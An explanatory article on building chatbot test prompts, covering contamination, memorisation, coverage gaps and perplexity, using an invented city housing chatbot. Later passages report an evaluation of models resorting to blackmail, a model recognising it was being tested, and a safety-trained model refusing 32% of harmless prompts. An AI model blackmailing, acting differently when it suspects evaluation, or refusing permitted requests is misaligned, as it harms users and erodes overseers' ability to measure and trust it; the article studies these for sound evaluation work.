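# Writing test prompts for chatbots that are new, varied and cover what stakeholders care about

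## What test prompts are for and how a set of them can mislead

A test prompt is a message sent to a chatbot to judge its reply. Developers use sets of test prompts before a release, and auditors and journalists use them afterwards, to find out whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, safe and fair. The result is usually a single percentage, which can be high even for a poor chatbot if the prompts are badly chosen.

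### How a chatbot works and how people test one

Current chatbots run on language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a high probability and "of" a low one. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while the German *Trägheit* takes three. The probabilities come from a training corpus, a very large body of text; Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on over 15 trillion tokens. The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses so that it answers questions. Test prompts can appear in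 the training data at either stage.

Work on test prompts often uses embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A good embedding puts "My landlord won't fix the heating" near "The radiators have been cold since Monday and the owner ignores me", although they share almost no words.

To test a chatbot, a tester sends it many prompts, records and judges each reply, and averages the judgements into a score. The judge can be a program that compares the reply with a known answer, a person, or a second language model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published test sets with a fixed way of scoring) and found that 81.3% used exact comparison, 17.1% used language models as judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Some used more than one method. Most benchmarks pair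 one message with one reply. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) object that such tests miss how people interpret an answer and act on it.

### An invented example: the housing chatbot

Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to give housing advice. The city, the chatbot and every prompt for it below are invented. Four groups of stakeholders, meaning people who use the chatbot, feel its effects or answer for it, each want particular things from it:

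| Stakeholder | Wants the chatbot to |
|---|---|
| Tenants | explain how to get a deposit back; give the right deadline for answering an eviction notice |
| Disabled tenants | explain how to ask for an adaptation such as a grab rail; give the right rule on assistance animals in no-pets buildings |
| Landlords | state the notice due before a rent increase; give the right rule on refusing tenants who pay with housing vouchers |
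| Caseworkers | name the right form for a shelter referral; send same-day emergencies to a human adviser |

That makes eight concerns, each narrow enough for a prompt to test.

The example is realistic. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023 and later extended it to city services in general. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The city's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) objected that the office had calculated this figure from the number of recorded prompts, and that using the number of questions users asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also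 looked at 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23 of them.

These figures can all be correct. The 48 questions may well have been a collection of trouble spots, in which case 23 out of 48 is not an estimate of the overall failure rate. But then it is unclear what 95% is an estimate of.

### A score is an inference from a sample

Suppose testers send the housing chatbot 200 prompts and judge 180 of the replies correct. The city wants to know how well the chatbot will answer the messages residents send next year, and it hopes to infer this from the sample of 200 prompts. Bean and colleagues likewise describe the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items.

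Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns the idea into arithmetic. Imagine that the test questions came at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The chatbot has some true average score on that population, and the observed average s̄ on n questions estimates it. If each reply is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

√( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ).

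For the housing chatbot, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 0.021. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 90%, from roughly 86% to 94%.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that people tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider uncertainty interval because it also has to account for which questions happened to be chosen. This element of chance can matter a good deal when people rank systems. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

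All of this assumes that the prompts were drawn at random, which is rare. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and only 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be at hand. Evaluators can still compute a standard error without random sampling, but it measures only chance variation. It does not account for systematic differences between the chosen prompts and the situations the chatbot will face, and it is too small if the prompts are not independent.

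### How the inference fails

Suppose the testers took their 200 prompts from the city's FAQ page, and that page, including the answers, was in the chatbot's training data. The chatbot might then get 180 right by reproducing what it was trained on, but it could do much worse when a tenant asks about a problem the page doesn't cover.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI had one model probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of each problem. Each of the three could reproduce, for some problems, the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. In one case, Google's model needed only the problem's ID. These results show that the models had seen some of the problems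 in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the set. The problem also occurs with openly documented models such as Olmo. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of Olmo's training data that found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported results.

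Residents will ask the housing chatbot plenty of stock questions, so a representative sample of their messages would include some that closely resemble the training data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, instead call for a test in which no item is too similar to anything the model has encountered before. The right choice depends on what the city wants to know. The city should include familiar questions in their natural proportion if it wants to estimate the chatbot's average performance next year, but it must exclude them if it wants to know whether the chatbot can handle a case nobody has written up. In either case, the sample should not consist of questions whose published answers the model has already encountered when most of the questions residents ask have no such answers.

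Near-copies do a different kind of damage. Suppose the 200 prompts are really 40 situations, each in five wordings. A chatbot that gets the deposit rule wrong in one wording will probably get it wrong in the other four, so the extra wordings add little information. Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) brings to the testing of language models:

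1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The 200 prompts are then worth about 48 independent ones, and the confidence interval stretches from 86–94% to roughly 81–99%.

The size of this problem varies between real sets. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, describes a set of 200 questions in which 66 from a single source fell into only 28 groups, one of them with 12 members. The effective number of questions was 162, so an interval that ignored the overlap would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11, which is fairly mild. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

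*FUSE* adds that duplication does not shift the average in expectation. This holds if the size of a group of near-copies is unrelated to how hard its questions are. Otherwise, a situation with 12 near-copies counts 12 times, and the average moves towards the chatbot's result on that situation.

Rewordings are still worth keeping, though it is a mistake to count five wordings of one situation as five situations. When the New York City Comptroller's staff asked the city's chatbot for a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old", they got no useful answer, but when they wrote "5 year old kid", they got a detailed one. A set with one wording per situation would have caught this failure only by luck.

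Finally, a set can leave out whole kinds of situation. If the housing prompts contain nothing about adaptations, the chatbot can score 95% and still mislead most of the disabled tenants who ask about them. Suppose a tenth of real messages concern adaptations, and the chatbot answers 40% of those and 95% of the rest correctly. Its true average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%, only 5.5 points below the test score, although it gets 60% of adaptation questions wrong. Adding more prompts on the topics already covered would make the 95% look more trustworthy without revealing this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can be reliable, in that it gives the same score repeatedly, while systematically under-covering what it should measure.

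Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, measured such a gap. They compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with ClimaQA, a benchmark of about 3,000 climate questions. They used a language model to label every question by topic, by what the asker wanted and by the form of answer expected. About 60% of the benchmark questions were for looking up facts, some 40 percentage points more than among real users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which were almost absent from the benchmark. To check whether the benchmark simply had too much atmospheric science, the researchers compared only the questions on that topic, and the differences in purpose and form remained. ClimaQA's makers set out to test graduate-level climate science, so its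 score can mislead someone who uses it to predict how well a chatbot will serve the public.

### Where prompts come from

Many testers write their prompts by hand; Bean and colleagues found handcrafted items in 43.3% of benchmarks. Larger sets have three main sources.

Corpus-based prompts come from existing text. Liu and colleagues took 1,706 of their climate questions from WildChat, a public log of conversations with chatbots, keeping only the first message of each conversation.

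Template-based prompts are made by filling the slots of a fixed sentence. *Evaluating Chatbots to Promote Users' Trust* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a small test of this kind, in which a student asked ChatGPT for the capitals of US states, varying the state and the name of the person asking. ChatGPT always gave the right capital, but with names common among African Americans, it also offered, unprompted, to talk about civil rights. Some sets combine templates with material from real users. IssueBench, for example, takes both its templates and the political issues it puts into them from real users' messages.

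Model-written prompts are those a language model generates from instructions or examples. In ClimaQA, for instance, a model generated the questions from textbooks, which is probably part of the reason so few of them resemble a request for advice.

### Novelty, diversity and coverage

Three properties of a prompt set correspond to the three failures, and each compares the prompts with something different.

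A prompt's novelty is how much it differs from anything in the training data of the chatbot's model, so the same prompt can be more novel for one model than for another. Because outsiders can rarely search the training data, researchers often use perplexity instead, which measures how predictable a text's wording is to a language model.

Diversity is how much the prompts in a set differ from one another. A tester can measure it using only the set and a way to compare two texts, such as the distance between their embeddings.

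Coverage is the share of concerns on a list, like the eight in the housing example, that the prompts test, so somebody has to draw up the list first.

A set can do well on any one of these and badly on the other two. Here are three tiny sets for the housing chatbot. Assume that the prompts in sets B and C all appear on public web pages in the training data.

| Set | Prompts | Novelty | Diversity | Coverage |
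|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "My landlord on Quince Row kept $340 of my deposit because my parrot imitates the smoke alarm. Can he?", then the same message with $345 and with $350 | High | Low | 1 of 8 |
| B | "What is a mortgage?"; "Write a poem about moving house."; "How do I get mould out of grout?" | Low | High | 0 of 8 |
| C | "What are the rules on ___?", filled in turn with deposits, eviction deadlines, grab rails, assistance animals, rent increases, housing vouchers, shelter referral forms and same-day emergencies | Low | Low | 8 of 8 |

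Set C has little diversity in wording or in the kind of request, but its subjects must differ, because eight separate concerns cannot all be about deposits. High coverage therefore brings some variety of subject, but it does not vary the phrasing or keep the prompts out of the training data.

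## Novelty: when has a model already seen a prompt?

A prompt can have new wording but otherwise repeat something the model has already seen. Suppose again that the housing chatbot's training data includes the city's FAQ page, which answers the question "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit after I move out?" The table lists prompts that resemble this question, from most to least similar.

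| Level of likeness | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit after I move out?" |
| Near-duplicate | "How long does my landlord have to refund my deposit after I move out?" |
| Paraphrase or translation | "I'm leaving my flat. When am I due the money I put down at the start?"; "¿Cuánto tiempo tiene mi casero para devolverme la fianza?" |
| Same pattern, new details | "I moved out on 3 March and it's now 20 April. Is my landlord late with my $900 deposit?" |
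| Same topic | "My flatmate paid half our deposit and has disappeared. Who gets her share?" |

A prompt is novel at a given level if nothing in the training data matches it at that level. The paraphrase is novel only in wording, while the flatmate question follows a novel pattern on a familiar topic. Few housing questions are novel in topic to a model trained on much of the web, and testers have little reason to want ones that are.

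The boundary between pattern and topic is the hardest to draw. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls a training text a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. In one example, the test item asks for a program that turns a list of lists into one flat list, and the training data contains a program that does this by another method. By this standard, the question about the $900 deposit duplicates the FAQ entry, because anyone who knows the deadline can answer it with a calendar. The flatmate question is not a duplicate, because knowing the deadline doesn't help answer it.

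### Contamination, memorisation and leaked answers

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, can lead to little memorisation, which is the model's retention of that material. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sometimes reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long. They suspected that models mostly copy text that appears many times in the training data. The 100-word passages the models copied did occur there far more often than passages picked at random.

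It also matters when in training a model saw a test item. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) showed this with translation tests in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 325 billion tokens and inserted test items into the data at chosen points. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. When they inserted 100 copies of the German–English items early in the larger model's training, its score jumped by about 70 points, but that gain shrank to about 40 points over roughly the next 100,000 training steps.

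Kocyigit and colleagues also varied which part of the test data leaked into training. Some models were trained on only the sentences to translate, some on only the translations, and some on both together. Training on both raised scores by up to 9 points in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger one. Training on only one side had small and inconsistent effects.

The FAQ entry includes an answer, so it is like a sentence published with its translation. A forum post in which a tenant asks about a deposit and gets no reply is like the sentence alone. If chatbot tests are affected in the same way as translation tests, the FAQ entry is a far greater threat to a test than the forum post. A tester who finds a prompt on the web should therefore check whether the page also contains the answer.

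### The argument for novel prompts

The argument has three premises:

1. The prompt, or something close to it, was in the training data.
2. Training on it changed the chatbot's reply.
3. The changed reply is a poor guide to how the chatbot replies to prompts it has not met.

An old prompt gives a misleading result only if all three conditions hold. If the chatbot would have given the right deposit deadline without the leak, the leak did not affect the result. If training on the FAQ taught the chatbot to answer every tenant's question about the deadline correctly, the leak raised the score, but the score is still accurate for questions about deadlines.

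### Was the prompt in the training data?

The oldest checks look for shared runs of words. In 2020, OpenAI flagged a test item for GPT-3 if any 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the training data. In 2022, Google flagged an item for PaLM if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. Kocyigit and colleagues used a token-based variant of the PaLM rule and found that about 10% of their test examples were in their training data before they added any to it.

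These rules catch little except copies. The FAQ question has 14 words, so it contains two sequences of 13 words and seven of eight words, all of which include the eighth word, "return". The near-duplicate above changes that word to "refund", so it shares no sequence of either length with the FAQ question.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measured this weakness on real data. It ran developers' checks on training texts that its own search had identified as semantic duplicates. The 13-word rule removed 6.1% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.1% of those for MBPP, a set of simpler Python exercises. All the checks together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

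The rules also raise false alarms. OpenAI's check on GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests. In every overlap the company inspected by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers about it.

If a corpus is public, anyone can count how often a phrase occurs in it. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) did this for RedPajama, a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of this size.

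They looked up the questions from three question-answering benchmarks and counted the token sequences that never occur in the corpus:

| Benchmark | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 4.8% | 21.1% | 44.4% |
| TriviaQA | 3.3% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| CoQA | 1.6% | 9.4% | 24.8% |

One of the missing sequences is "asked king to send him", an ordinary phrase. Unseen wording is therefore easy to produce and is little evidence that a prompt is novel. A ten-token question contains six sequences of five tokens. If each had a 44.4% chance of being absent from the corpus, independently of the others, about 97% of such questions would contain at least one unseen sequence. The true share is probably lower because the sequences overlap and so are not independent. Still, a great many ordinary questions would count as novel if one unseen five-token sequence were enough.

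Corpus size presumably matters too. McCoy and colleagues found that 31% of the three-word sequences in human-written test text did not appear in a training set of only 103 million words. They counted words rather than tokens and used a different kind of text, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a corpus thousands of times larger would very likely contain many more of these short sequences.

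To find paraphrases and shared patterns, a tester has to search by meaning. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes such a search of Olmo's training data. The researchers computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining data and for all of the later training data, then had a language model judge whether the texts closest to each test item were semantic duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a tester who checked just the top search result would have missed most of the CodeForces problems that had duplicates.

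When the training data is not public, testers can use perplexity or text written after the model's training ended. They can also search the web for their prompts. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* for 513 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

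Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, work from the model's own probabilities instead. Their method, CoDeC, exploits the fact that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar kind of text better after seeing another sample of it. If the model has trained on that kind of text, another sample teaches it little and may even interfere with what it has memorised. For each text x in a set, CoDeC computes the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once with another text from the set placed in front of x and once with x alone, and takes the difference:

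Δ(x) = logprob(x after another text) − logprob(x alone).

The contamination score is the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative.

On models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Min-K%, an older method based on the least predictable tokens in a text, reached 78.5%. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so they might have differed from the training datasets in other ways too. But when Zawalski and colleagues trained models further on previously unseen datasets, the scores for those datasets rose above 90%, which is hard to explain by the datasets' age.

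CoDeC also flags text that is related to the training data but not in it. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, CoDeC gave high contamination scores to MMLU questions left out of its training. They therefore warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. This is hardly a drawback for someone writing test prompts, because a set whose style and structure the model has already learned is not novel in pattern, whether or not the individual prompts leaked.

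The method needs access to token probabilities, and it scores a whole set of about 100 or more texts, not a single prompt. A very varied set can score as high as 60% without any contamination, because seeing one random example doesn't help the model predict the next. A set of test prompts should be varied, so a middling score is hard to interpret unless the tester compares several models.

### Did training on it change the reply?

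A model may score higher on leaked prompts than on unleaked ones even if it has never seen the leaked prompts, because the prompts that leak may be the popular ones, and popular questions may be easier.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this problem with 2,048 new tasks. Each involves a short database query or Python program with one value missing, and the model has to pick the value from four candidates. Singh chose the correct value arbitrarily and linked it to a code name. Nothing in the task reveals the link, so a model that has not seen it can only guess and should score 25%. Singh then trained two versions of each model with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One version was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each answer appeared in two formats, with 32 copies of each. Because exactly one version had seen the answer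 to each task, differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the gap between scores on seen and unseen tasks.

| Model and task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain with names changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
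| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The gains are in percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for each excludes zero, so exposure did change the replies. It changed them less than one might expect. Even after 64 exposures to each answer, the best model picked the right value only 36% of the time. This is partly because Singh ran the adapters at a reduced scale, so the gains are not estimates of what a real leak would do. The experiment also tested only leaked answers, so the effect of a leaked prompt on its own remains unknown from these results.

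Rewording barely reduced the gain, so paraphrasing a leaked prompt may not make it usable again. This also weakens a popular test for memorisation, which is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and gave both versions to six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. With about 100 questions, chance alone can move a model's score by several points, and GPT-4o's own wording may have been easier for it. Even a model whose score held steady might have learned the answers in a form that does not depend on the wording, as Singh's models did.

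The effect also grows with the number of copies and the size of the model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on small models (34 to 344 million parameters) trained on data with 0 to 3,162 copies of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter model of Kocyigit and colleagues was sensitive to a single copy. Current commercial chatbots are probably much larger, so a prompt may not be safe even if its answer appeared only once or twice.

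Leaks during the later stages of training can also raise benchmark scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The same model averaged 53.3% when trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million clean examples. The leak therefore raised the average more than half as much as training on roughly 80 times as many clean examples did.

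### Does the changed reply mislead?

In Singh's experiment, an arbitrary answer to one task doesn't help with any other, but a real leak can teach a model something useful.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tested this by training Olmo on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then testing it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%, both on the half whose duplicates the model had seen and on the other half. The inflated score therefore accurately predicted performance on other MuSR items. On TrueDetective, a different test of a similar kind, accuracy stayed at about 28%. This suggests that the improvement didn't generalise, although the model was close to guessing on TrueDetective before the training, so the test might have missed a modest improvement in reasoning.

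On the Python exercises in MBPP, the effect depended on the kind of duplicate. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the items the model had seen and by only 2.4 on the others, which fits the argument for novel prompts. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on seen items and 7.2 on the others. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something about programming.

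Kocyigit and colleagues similarly compared their leaked translation test with the following year's edition, which had not leaked. When both the sentences and their translations had leaked, average scores rose by up to 26 BLEU points more on the leaked test, and most of that gain came from memorisation.

So a test made of the city's stock questions may correctly predict how the chatbot answers other stock questions but badly overstate how well it will handle the question about the vanished flatmate.

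Exposure to the same topic seems harmless by comparison. When the researchers trained Olmo on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to the MuSR items, accuracy hardly changed (68.6% and 65.3% in two versions of the experiment). Equivalent training for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. I would not read much into that drop, but I see no sign here that testers need to avoid familiar topics. Testers who want to make a claim about unfamiliar cases should aim for a new pattern.

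### Tests of behaviour

Some prompts test how a chatbot behaves rather than what it knows. For example, a landlord might ask the housing chatbot for an advert that discreetly puts off tenants with vouchers. Many replies would be acceptable, so there is no answer key to leak. But developers train chatbots on similar requests paired with replies they approve of, which has the same effect as leaking an answer. The first two premises of the argument may then be true by design, since the developer included the request in order to change the reply. The improved behaviour may or may not extend to requests that look different.

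On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an evaluation that puts a model in situations where it might, for example, resort to blackmail. Training the model to behave well in similar ethical dilemmas reduced the misbehaviour that this evaluation measured, but not the misbehaviour that separate automated audits found, so the evaluation became less useful for detecting a problem that was still there. Other training did carry over to unfamiliar situations, such as training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for its model Claude and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. A behavioural prompt should therefore differ from the scenarios used in safety training in more than its names and details.

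A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025 and quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company withheld the full results of an evaluation built on three outlandish scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the test when it did not mention it, since the prompts were all variants of the same three plots. Such recognition does not require contamination, because a model might take a murder plot for a test even if that plot had never appeared anywhere before.

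For publicly available safety and bias benchmarks, the evidence comes mostly from checks that found no sign that the model had already seen the prompts. *InvThink* (2025), which presents a method of safety training, reports no overlap between its training data and the 313 harmful requests in the benchmark StrongREJECT. The trained model produced no harmful reply in 300 attempts on that benchmark. The lack of overlap makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised replies to those requests, although an overlap check could easily miss paraphrases. The StrongREJECT result also doesn't show how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Even after the researchers added a penalty for refusing safe requests, the model refused 32% of the harmless prompts in another test, XSTest.

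*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) reports that a Min-K% check found no suspicious items in four social-bias datasets, including BBQ and StereoSet. The researchers concluded that the models were extremely unlikely to have been pretrained on the material. That seems too confident, since the method reached an AUC of only 78.5% in the comparison with CoDeC. Their better argument is that only training on the bias scenarios together with people's judgements of them would affect their results, and they know of no such training in the 12 models they studied. This argument relies on the distinction between a leaked prompt and a leaked answer. Outsiders can rarely confirm that no such training took place, because few developers publish the data they use for safety training.

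## How perplexity under a reference model is calculated and calibrated

Perplexity can substitute for a search of the training data because a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. An unusually low perplexity therefore suggests that the training data included the text or something close to it, although some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

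To score a prompt, a program runs it through the model and records the probability the model gave each token before reaching it. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. That makes 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and one more bit for each further halving. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise of the prompt's N tokens:

perplexity = 2^( −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

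where p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it. Natural logarithms give the same result if e replaces 2 as the base.

Here are two invented prompts of four tokens each, with probabilities chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Prompt | Token probabilities | Surprise in bits | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is my rent late" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 1.75 | 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4 |
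| "Do parrots void leases" | 1/8, 1/32, 1/64, 1/4 | 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 16 | 4 | 2^4 = 16 |

A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from 16 equally likely ones. *zip2zip* (2025), which presents a way of adapting a model's tokens to the text, gives an equivalent definition without logarithms. It multiplies the probabilities of the N tokens together and takes the N-th root of the inverse. For the parrot prompt, the product is 1/65,536, and the fourth root of 65,536 is 16.

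### Scores that do not compare

Some authors report the average surprise and call it perplexity, so the parrot prompt would score 4 instead of 16. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise, as equivalent measures. The two rank texts in the same order, but their values differ. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gives GPT-4 a log-perplexity of about 0.91. This figure cannot be a perplexity, because no probability exceeds 1 and perplexity is therefore never below 1. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5 if the logarithm is natural and 1.9 if it is base 2.

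A less obvious problem is that perplexity depends on the tokeniser, the part of a model that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model cuts "Do parrots void leases" into eight tokens instead of four but gives the whole text the same probability, equivalent to 16 bits. The average falls from 4 bits per token to 2, and the perplexity falls from 16 to 4, although both models predict the text equally well.

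The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. The parrot prompt is 22 bytes long, so both models score it at 16/22, or about 0.73 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this only partly solves the problem. They compared two published tokenisers with the same number of possible tokens, using untrained models that gave every token the same probability. The scores on the same English text differed by 0.88 bits per byte because one tokeniser split the text into fewer tokens.

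Scores also depend on the text. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to Pachocki's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that readers cannot compare the levels of the two curves, because each company uses its own data and units. A tester should likewise compare a prompt's perplexity only with that of other texts the same model has scored in the same way.

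### Choosing a reference model

Many commercial chatbots don't provide the probabilities of the tokens in a user's message. To test one of them, the tester has to calculate perplexity with a reference model that does, instead of with the target model, which would be the obvious choice.

Even researchers with access to training data sometimes prefer perplexity to a search. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, searched the training data of Meta's OPT for 108 wordings of a news-classification instruction and found only nine verbatim. They used perplexity instead because it can also reflect close variants, and showed that instructions with lower perplexity worked better in most of their tasks. The model may have been more familiar with those instructions, but clearer instructions may also be more predictable. The search found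 too few exact matches to check perplexity against the data.

Testers can choose from three main kinds of reference model. A base model here is a model that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Reference model | What a low score suggests about the target | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own base model | Its early training data held this wording or something close | Prompts added in later training |
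| An open model with a searchable training corpus | The wording is common in public text that the target's developer probably used too | Private or licensed data, and text newer than the corpus |
| A small or older model | The wording is ordinary, so the target would probably predict it well even without having seen it | Rare or recent text that the target has memorised |

The target's own base model gives the most direct evidence, but it is available only if the developer has released it. Instruction training changes how well a model predicts human writing, so scores from the finished chatbot model can mislead, even though that model has also been through the later training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-trained versions on five collections of conversations.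 The instruction-trained models gave their own text very low perplexity and human messages much higher perplexity, while for the base models the two were nearly equal. Under an instruction-trained model, a tenant's ordinary question could therefore look novel just because a person wrote it. A tester who suspects a leak in later training can still score prompts with the finished model, but must score the comparison texts with it too.

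For a chatbot built on a closed model, an open model such as Olmo is usually the best substitute. If a prompt gets a low score, the tester can search Olmo's training data for copies. Olmo's developers also held out 18,523 documents, from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, to measure the perplexity of Olmo 3 (*Byte Language Models*, 2026). But if the housing chatbot runs on a different company's model, a low score under Olmo is only indirect evidence about that model. The inference depends on how much the two training sets overlap, which the tester cannot measure.

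Small models take little compute to run, and their scores can be useful for work on larger ones. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues used small models to select training text that improved larger models. A small model's perplexity is therefore some evidence of a text's quality as training data, but it doesn't show whether a larger model has already seen the text. Older models have the advantage that they cannot have memorised newer text. If a model trained in 2019 predicts a web page from 2025 well, the page must either use ordinary wording or repeat older text.

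A neural network isn't even necessary. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung et al., 2026) measures how well the word frequencies in a known corpus match those in a benchmark. This shows whether a prompt's vocabulary is rare, but it ignores word order, so "my landlord kept my deposit" and "deposit my kept landlord my" get the same score.

### Li's two baselines

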